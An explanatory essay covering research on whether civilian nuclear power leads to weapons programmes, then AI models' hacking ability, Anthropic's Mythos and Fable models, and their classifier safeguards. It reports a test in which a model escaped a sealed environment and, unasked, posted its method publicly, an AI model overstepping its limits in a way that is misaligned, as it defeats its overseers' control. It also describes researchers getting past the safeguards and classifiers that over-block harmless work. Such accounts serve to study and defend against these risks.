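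Fuhrmann's "Spreading Temptation" is about a temptation close to the one Holdren described in 1983, in which civilian nuclear technology makes a later bomb cheaper. Fuhrmann found that the link between civilian nuclear aid and weapons was strongest in countries that faced security threats. India, one of his two case studies, already had the CIRUS research reactor when the threat from China increased Indian interest in a bomb.

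This kind of comparison is hard to interpret because suppliers choose whom to help. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments give nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, win over the enemies of their enemies, and support other democracies. A country that receives help because it shares an enemy with the supplier already has a reason to want a bomb. A government that secretly wants one also has a reason to seek agreements. Researchers can adjust for known rivalries and past conflicts, but not for unrecorded intentions.

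Four critics objected to Fuhrmann's article the following year in the journal that had published it (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*), and Fuhrmann replied. According to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), Matthew Kroenig, one of the four, traced the risk of proliferation to sensitive technology, whereas Fuhrmann traced it to peaceful nuclear cooperation in general. By "sensitive", Kroenig means enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

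The two findings are compatible, but they call for different policies. If sensitive technology accounts for most of the risk, governments can concentrate on a few kinds of plant. If ordinary cooperation adds to the risk, they would also have to watch reactor sales and physics training. On this second view, even the IAEA's aid programme would be suspect. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving the agency's technical help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons.

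### Miller's count of reactors

In a 2017 article, Nicholas Miller asked the narrower question of whether nuclear electricity in particular leads to weapons. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. He left out research reactors because the policy debate was about power stations, and because many countries with research reactors, such as Ghana, Jamaica and Norway, never built power reactors. For weapons he used a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, in which a country is classed as "pursuing" a bomb once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment with no other use.

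Miller found 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued a bomb. Several of them, including Finland, Japan and both German states, had good reason to worry about their security. Another 17 countries pursued a bomb at some point after 1954, the year the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Ten of these had an energy programme during at least part of the pursuit, but the energy programme came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor when the pursuit began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor started up eleven months after its weapons programme began.

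Miller then calculated how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. His unit was the country-year, meaning one country in one year. The numbers of starts in this table follow from his percentages.

| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme without one | Yearly chance with one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 0.25 per cent (14 starts in 5,606 country-years) | 0.17 per cent (1 in 592) | 0.70 |
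| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20 per cent (11 in 5,418) | 0.51 per cent (4 in 780) | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if energy programmes made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and neither of these gaps meets that threshold. The second gap would matter a great deal if it were real, because over 30 years a yearly chance of 0.20 per cent adds up to about 6 per cent, and a yearly chance of 0.51 per cent to about 14 per cent.

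But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which would make a bomb easier to build in any case. Miller adjusted for this with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bE + c_1X_1 + c_2X_2 + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in the following year, $E$ is 1 if it has an energy programme and 0 if not, and each $X$ is another factor that might matter, such as wealth. The method estimates $a$, $b$ and each $c$ from the data. The odds ratio, $e^b$, is the factor by which an energy programme multiplies the odds when every $X$ stays the same, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

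After Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds ratio for having a reactor in operation or under construction was 1.4, far from statistically significant. The odds ratio for industrial capacity was 7.24. He ran nine versions of the analysis, combining three measures of nuclear energy with three sets of controls. In seven, nuclear energy programmes were associated with lower odds of pursuing a bomb, but none of the nine estimates for nuclear energy was statistically significant.

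He chose not to adjust for foreign nuclear aid or membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An energy programme might lead to weapons by bringing in foreign technology, and adjusting for that technology would hide part of the effect he was looking for. His measure of industrial capacity may have caused a little of the same problem, because it is partly based on electricity production, which includes the output of nuclear power stations.

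### How much 15 starts can show

All of these results depend on about 15 starts. A rough calculation from the second row of the table gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 8. The raw figures are therefore compatible with energy programmes slightly reducing the odds of a weapons programme or multiplying them eightfold. The first row includes a single start in a country with an operating reactor, and its interval is about 0.09 to 5.

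Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, so they could easily miss a real effect. He replies that a strong effect should still produce large positive estimates, and most of his were small and negative. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reactors make a bomb likely, but it is less persuasive against a moderate effect. A true odds ratio of 1.4 would raise a 6 per cent chance over 30 years to about 8 per cent, and a study with 15 starts would probably not detect it.

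A single country can also change the results. When Miller left Iran out of the simplest version for reactors operating or under construction, the odds ratio fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the p-value rose from 0.09 to 0.26. He considers Iran's place in the data "questionable at best", because work at Bushehr had already stopped when the weapons programme began during the Iran-Iraq War.

The anti-nuclear network WISE International accused Miller of favouring the results he liked. It said that the doubling in the second row was statistically significant and that he had avoided this finding by switching to a stricter threshold. But the doubling is not significant at 0.05, which is the standard threshold. WISE had a better point about reactors under construction. A country building its first power station is already training engineers and signing foreign contracts, and already has an excuse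 to ask for fuel plants.

Subtracting one row of the table from the other isolates the countries that had a power reactor under construction but none in operation. They account for 188 country-years and three starts, a rate of 1.6 per cent a year, which is about eight times the rate for countries with no reactor at all. Three starts are too few to prove anything, and Iran is one of them. National ambition could also have produced both programmes at once. If there is a dangerous period, though, these figures suggest it comes while a country is building its first reactors, before it depends on them for electricity.

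### From pursuit to a bomb

Miller also asked whether an energy programme helped countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine such countries with energy programmes succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). The success rates were 44 and 37.5 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

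North Korea is hard to classify. An international consortium led by the United States began building a power reactor there in 2002 as part of a deal to freeze the country's plutonium production, but stopped the following year. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to North Korea's own reactors, and the country did not formally tell the IAEA about them until 1992, seven years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller therefore counts it as having no energy programme. If it is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 per cent with an energy programme and 28.5 per cent without, a large gap but still not a statistically significant one.

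Results also differ between other researchers' lists. On Philipp Bleek's list, countries without energy programmes succeeded more often, 60 per cent against 50, but slightly less often if North Korea is counted as having an energy programme. On Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's list, they succeeded more often either way. So few countries have tried to build a bomb that the comparison can't settle whether power programmes help them succeed.

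French officials chose a type of power reactor that could produce weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and used those reactors to make both electricity and plutonium for bombs. This contradicts the claim by Goldstein and his co-authors that power plants "have not contributed to weapons proliferation". France had decided to seek the bomb before it began building power reactors, so the reactors helped its weapons programme but did not cause it.

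### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and at least 24 countries in his data, including Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Those five all pursued a bomb, so they can strengthen the link between cooperation and weapons in Fuhrmann's study, though some may have signed their agreements after they began seeking a bomb. In Miller's study, they count as countries that pursued a bomb without nuclear energy, which weakens the link.

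WISE International disputes two of these five classifications, Australia and Iraq. It would count both countries under energy, which would raise the energy total from 10 of the 17 to 12. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister from 1968 to 1971, pushed for a power reactor and later said it could provide electricity and "if you decided later on, it could make an atomic bomb". Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in Iraq's weapons programme, recalled a 1973 decision to acquire a research reactor, a fuel factory and reprocessing facilities under the pretext of preparing for nuclear power stations.

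Neither country began building a power reactor, so moving them would break Miller's rule. The objection is therefore to the rule itself. The rule is reasonable for Miller's question, which was whether power stations lead to weapons. It is less useful for judging civilian nuclear technology as a whole, because a government can use a plan for power stations as cover without building any. His count also excludes research reactors, so the reactor that made India's plutonium doesn't affect his results.

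Miller's explanation for the difference is political. An energy programme is far larger than a research project or an aid agreement, so it attracts more attention from other governments. It is also worth more to the country that owns it, which makes the threat of losing it more powerful. On this view, small-scale cooperation can be riskier than a power station because it passes on knowledge without creating much dependence.

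This would reconcile the two studies, but Fuhrmann's later work doesn't fit it neatly. When he separated the agreements by type, those on nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons. Miller replies that many of these agreements never led to construction.

### Programmes without power stations

If nuclear power programmes attract attention, a government that wants a bomb may do better without a power programme. Israel began secretly building a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s. American intelligence did not learn of the weapons programme until a few years later, and tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s.

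North Korea started building a plutonium-producing reactor in about 1980. American intelligence noticed the construction in 1982, but realised only in 1984 that the reactor was larger than it had thought and better suited to making plutonium. By 1989, when the United States became convinced that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons, North Korea had finished the reactor and begun work on a reprocessing plant. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

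In Iraq, suspicion of reactors helped mislead analysts looking for a weapons programme. Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by secretly acquiring enrichment technology. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It judged that Iraq's chances of being able to build a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on getting a foreign reactor, "preferably a power reactor". Iraq was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 led to the dismantling of its programme.

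Centrifuges make the secret route easier. Scott Kemp, whose research Miller cites, found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build them on its own, and that most countries that did so went undetected at the time. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off few signs that outsiders can detect. Keeping a country from building power stations therefore does little to stop a determined government, and it may leave outsiders with fewer ways to find out what that government is doing.

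Weapons programmes without power stations could still depend on civilian technology. WISE International points out that North Korea's reprocessing plant followed the design of a Belgian plant that had served the nuclear power industry. North Korea also bought enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network, whose designs came from Urenco. These cases support Miller's conclusion about power stations more than they support trusting the rest of the industry.

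### Easier detection and costlier sanctions

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes restrain governments in two ways, by making a weapons programme harder to hide and by giving the country more to lose from sanctions. He tested the first idea with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing a bomb. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already compared these assessments with what later became known.

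| American assessment of the weapons programme | Country with an energy programme | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated its progress | 15 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Accurate | 37 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Overestimated its progress | 48 per cent | 15 per cent |

American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country had power reactors. But they were barely more accurate, because they mostly overestimated the programme's progress instead. This suggests that reactors made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. In countries where a reactor was already running, though, analysts seem to have made fewer errors of both kinds.

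The extra suspicion could still help prevent weapons, because a government that expects scrutiny may decide not to pursue them, but it also leads to false alarms. The evidence is limited to documents that the US government chose to release, which may leave out some of its worst failures. Repeated assessments of the same country also aren't independent of one another.

The figures on sanctions support the same conclusion. Between 1945 and 2000, countries that had a nuclear energy programme while pursuing a bomb were under American non-proliferation sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for those pursuing a bomb without such a programme. Such sanctions can do more damage to a country with nuclear power stations because few countries can supply the fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors,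 and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Sweden shows how a country can come to depend on its suppliers. In the late 1940s it planned an energy programme that would produce weapons plutonium as "a side effect". By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them for bombs would have gone against the spirit of the two countries' cooperation agreement. A reprocessing plant would not have made economic sense for civilian purposes until 1975. Swedish officials then concluded that light-water reactors would be cheaper to run, but these needed enriched uranium from the United States, which came with American inspections. The United States kept the uranium's price low to encourage countries to choose these reactors. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb partly because it could no longer build one without crippling its electricity programme.

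The most direct evidence of what officials were thinking comes from Taiwan. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to supply half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under similar pressure.

Miller calls these easy cases for his argument because all three countries were allies or friends of the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also risked losing American military protection, so the risk of losing nuclear fuel was only part of the pressure on them.

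This restraint failed in the four countries that built bombs alongside energy programmes. The United States didn't threaten France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests mattered more. South Africa was under sanctions partly because of apartheid, so its leaders expected little relief if they gave up the bomb. The country also used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that made its bomb material, and American intelligence mostly underestimated what it was doing. WISE International says the later American nuclear deal with India may have led allies such as Japan and South Korea to expect that any punishment would be short-lived.

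The political scientist William Spaniel offers another explanation for why so few countries have built a bomb. He estimates that more than five times as many countries could have developed nuclear weapons as did, and he credits negotiated deals in which rivals or protectors offered concessions. A country doesn't need a nuclear power station to make such a deal. If he is right, some of the restraint that Miller attributes to energy programmes would have existed without them.

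### What advocates say now

Some supporters of nuclear power have overstated Miller's result. His summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, says only that countries with energy programmes have not been "significantly more likely" to pursue or acquire weapons. Ben Heard, an Australian advocate, cited Miller when he wrote that embracing nuclear power makes a nation "empirically less likely" to start a weapons programme. But Miller had only failed to find an increase, which is different from finding a decrease, especially with so few cases.

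The American campaigner Michael Shellenberger went further and claimed that nuclear energy prevents the spread of weapons. Like Heard, he compared South Korea, which has nuclear power stations and no bomb, with North Korea, which has a bomb and no nuclear power stations. The comparison leaves out South Korea's attempt to build a bomb in the 1970s and the civilian origins of much of North Korea's equipment. By 2018 Shellenberger had changed his argument. According to Gilinsky and Sokolski, he accepted that nuclear power stations bring a country closer to a bomb and presented this as an advantage because it might deter enemies.

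Lovering and Tariq (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports*, published in January. They note that more than 30 countries have commercial nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons. They accept that India misused a civilian programme, but say that most countries seeking a bomb have set up military programmes instead. In their view the danger comes from enriching fuel, not from owning a power station, and almost every country new to nuclear power will import its fuel from an established supplier. They apply the same reasoning to small modular reactors, factory-built designs that often need more highly enriched fuel, and focus on where that fuel is enriched.

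The distinction between power stations and fuel plants fits most of the historical evidence. But Lovering and Tariq are too confident about inspection when they say that the international community "immediately caught and sanctioned" violations by Iran and North Korea. Iran had worked on enrichment for well over a decade before an exiled opposition group exposed Natanz, and North Korea had probably separated plutonium for a bomb before there was an organised international response. The comparison of 30 countries with nine also leaves out nuclear latency. By one count that Miller uses, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a bomb, and 15 of them had energy programmes.

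### Did the fear defeat its own prediction?

Miller's phrase "self-defeating prophecy" implies that fear of nuclear power produced the controls that weakened its link with weapons. If he is right, Heard and others who cite the record are answering a different question from the one that worried officials in the 1950s. The statistics estimate how often power programmes lead to weapons in a world with inspections, intelligence and sanctions, but they can't show how often this would have happened without those controls. A low rate with the controls in place is therefore a poor reason to remove them.

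The same reasoning could excuse almost any failed prediction of disaster, since the forecaster can always claim that the warning prevented it. It needs evidence that the warning changed what people did, and here some exists. In 1957 the US National Security Council wrote that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. A government study dated 23 May 1974, five days after India's test, recommended vigorous nuclear cooperation to keep influence over foreign programmes. The Taiwanese meeting and the Swedish decision show buyers responding to that influence.

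The timing also loosely fits the idea that controls weakened the link between energy programmes and weapons. France built its bomb before the United States had a strong non-proliferation policy, and Sweden planned its dual-purpose programme before it depended on American fuel. Miller found no significant link after 1968, which is consistent with this idea, but he found none over the whole period either, so his statistics don't show that controls weakened the link.

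The fear that had these effects was targeted. The officials behind the 1957 and 1974 documents wanted to sell reactors, and the sales gave them leverage. If broad suspicion had stopped the trade, Taiwan would have had no American fuel to lose. It might also have had less material for a bomb, and no study can determine which would have mattered more. Public alarm may have pushed politicians to act, but Miller's evidence covers governments and intelligence agencies, not the public.

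Officials correctly saw that civilian programmes make a bomb easier to build, and they acted on it, so the fear was not irrational just because the expected wave of new nuclear powers never came. The record counts much more strongly against the claim that power stations usually lead to weapons, since 28 countries had power stations, or had begun building them, without pursuing a bomb.

Miller's policy advice follows from this. He wants the United States to pay for inspection and intelligence, and to become a major reactor exporter again. He opposes making every buyer formally renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because buyers can turn to Russia, which does not require it. He would rather discourage enrichment and reprocessing plants quietly, through diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. WISE International considers this circular, because the main purpose of the leverage would be to stop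 the plants he would not make buyers renounce.

Miller's findings may be a poor guide to the future if the controls weaken. By 2017 American companies had won export orders for only four of the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia dominated the market. Miller thought Washington could use trade, finance and military aid as leverage in place of nuclear fuel, and that China's export policy was becoming stricter. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute argued that cooperation against proliferation among the United States, Russia and China had faltered, and described Russia and China as "spoilers".

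The United States has also relaxed some of its own restrictions. Its support for South Korean enrichment and reprocessing reverses a long-standing bipartisan policy, according to *Markey, Merkley, Van Hollen, Wyden Urge Trump to Keep Longstanding Ban*, from Senator Merkley's office. The four senators reminded President Trump that in 2016 he had suggested South Korea should develop nuclear weapons.

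## Hacking and code-breaking ability in general-purpose AI

Whether an AI model can be good at programming without being good at hacking became a practical question in 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. Instead, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also gave them $100 million in credits to check their own systems.

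Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also suggests two less public-spirited motives for withholding the model. Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve it widely, and withholding it kept rivals from learning from it. Those motives may have been real, but outside testers soon confirmed the model's hacking ability.

### Where the skill came from

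Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill was a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy here means the ability to work on a long task without a person directing each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports large improvements on many kinds of test, which fits this explanation.

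The improvement in hacking was abrupt. In one experiment, the team gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. The model had to turn them into exploits, meaning code or data that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, or in 72 per cent of attempts according to Understanding AI. However, the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and most of the successes used the same two flaws.

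A second experiment tested the models on about a thousand open-source projects. The team graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from a simple crash (level 1) to complete control of the program (level 5). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So for a while the company had a model with much of the useful skill and little of the harmful one. But nobody had designed that gap, and it closed when the company's models next improved in general ability.

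Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic trained the model to do, and the company has some reason to present the danger as an unavoidable result of progress. "Not explicitly trained" also doesn't mean that the training data left out the subject, because public text and code contain a great deal about security flaws. Still, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to an early version of Mythos Preview on several security tests. If neither company was aiming for hacking skill, it probably came from something both were improving, such as programming ability.

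The model also helped people without expertise. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote, and the team doesn't say how many attempts failed.

Anthropic also worried that the model might use its skill in ways nobody had requested. Testers asked an early version to break out of a sealed test environment and send a message to a researcher. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

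### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts.

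Those exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial plant.

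A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial plant in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to show that 6 is a real improvement on the earlier version's 3 on the company network. But no model had finished the industrial simulation before.

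These networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so an attacker with more computing power might get further.

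Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, bases its answer on a distinction between finding flaws and building exploits. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, or had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

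The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But they were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

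Epoch AI concludes that the claims were more than hype, because the ability to build exploits had clearly improved sharply. It thinks the main gains in finding flaws may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

### Why repairing and attacking draw on the same skill

A security flaw is often a place where a programmer assumed something that is not always true, for example that a name will never be longer than a certain length. To find the flaw, someone reads the code, notices the assumption and thinks of a case that breaks it. Up to this point, a person who wants to repair the program does the same work as a person who wants to break into it. The first then rewrites the code, and the second builds an exploit.

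Building exploits also has defensive uses. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is, which saves developers from chasing false alarms. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos Preview this way on its own code. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors check 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. A model that could not reason about attacks would be worse at confirming flaws and judging their severity.

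A software update that repairs a flaw also helps attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call an update "a roadmap to the bug" and point out that many computers go without it for some time. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As defenders find and repair more flaws, computer owners have more updates to install before attackers can exploit the flaws those updates reveal.

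Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random data until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now use them routinely to make software safer. Mozilla's experience supports this view. Its Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single version of the browser. Two versions earlier, Opus 4.6 had helped find 22.

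But much of the world's software has no full-time repair team like Firefox's. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Understanding AI says that many systems have been safe mainly because skilled hackers are expensive, and that a cheap model removes that protection. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect the transition to be "tumultuous" and accept that attackers could have the advantage at first.

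### One model as two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a more advanced version of the model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted security teams and infrastructure companies. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests on dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is notified. The classifiers also check for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5.

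Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, observes that Anthropic separated access and controls from the core model without reducing what the model could do. This matches the company's own tests, in which Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with the classifiers on but, without them, was the most capable model at hacking that Anthropic had ever tested. On a test of complete simulated attacks that Epoch AI cites, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time. Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over, succeeded 16.6 per cent of the time, so it also has some of the skill.

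This makes the ability separable in a limited sense. Anthropic can withhold it from most customers and still give them the rest of the model, but the model itself retains the ability. This works only while Anthropic keeps the model on computers it controls and the classifiers keep blocking access to the ability. It cannot work for an open-weight model, because the people who download one decide which safeguards to run.

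In early tests, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal method of defeating the classifiers and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks complete protection is probably impossible, and aims to make any remaining method so slow and costly that the company can detect misuse before it spreads.

The figure of 5 per cent is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology. It therefore understates the inconvenience to security staff and biologists, who bore most of it. At launch, the classifiers redirected most biology and chemistry requests, and Anthropic set them to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It has not published how many of the redirected requests were real attempts at misuse.

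Axios reports that OpenAI has a similar system, which limits unrestricted access to its models for security work to government partners, corporate partners and vetted researchers. Both companies direct their suspicion at particular abilities and at users they have not checked.

### The suspension in June

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

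The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all of them, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

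If this is right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that the public could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

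About 100 security leaders had asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Peter Swire, a security and privacy specialist who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the government's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. He compared the order to the early 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of encryption products as munitions. It loosened many of those rules later in the decade.

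Swire was right about the order's effect, though he was guessing at the motive. The order named only two models and one group of users, but all of Fable 5's customers lost access to it for nearly three weeks, including those who used it for office work or medical research. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired in that time.

### What changed in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement and narrowed what the public version blocks.

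| Version | What the public model, Fable, redirects | Who can use Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (June 2026) | Finding flaws, building exploits, and most biology and chemistry | Project Glasswing partners |
| 5.1 | Building exploits, test break-ins and some kinds of flaw-finding; research biology | Vetted users, at first only a set of American organisations |
| 5.2 (November 2026) | Building exploits, test break-ins and most biology research | Organisations that apply through two verification programmes |

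The most important change came in version 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public could now use Fable to find software flaws but not to develop exploits for them. This limit is sensible, and it is close to the distinction Epoch AI drew. Defenders badly need to find flaws, and older models were already good at finding them, so blocking Fable 5.1 from finding them would have denied attackers little. But a list of unrepaired flaws is still valuable to an attacker who can write exploits without help.

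Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two still share the same underlying model. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity. Version 5.1 had already cut cybersecurity interventions by around 60 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the public model now interrupts cybersecurity work about a sixth as often as it did in June. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as strong as before.

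Meanwhile the hacking ability that safeguards are meant to restrain has grown. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published flaws and it rediscovered 89.6 per cent, while Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. These scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability, since Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can remember a published flaw from its training. Better evidence comes from a security firm, which found that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found.

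Anthropic has also given more defenders access to its models. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October its verification programme for security professionals has had three levels of access. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining that programme, which gives them the model's help with repairs but not unrestricted use of it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to selling only the defensive half of the skill.

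### Code-breaking

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption. Governments and companies are therefore moving to "post-quantum" systems. Several of the American standards for these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem looks like this:

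$$\mathbf{b} = A\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{e} \pmod q$$

$A$ is a public table of numbers, $\mathbf{s}$ is the secret, and $\mathbf{e}$ is a list of small random errors. "Mod $q$" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $q$. Anyone could work out $\mathbf{s}$ from $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$ with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them. To save space and time, designers often build $A$ from a few numbers repeated in a pattern. An attacker may be able to exploit the pattern in these "structured" lattices.

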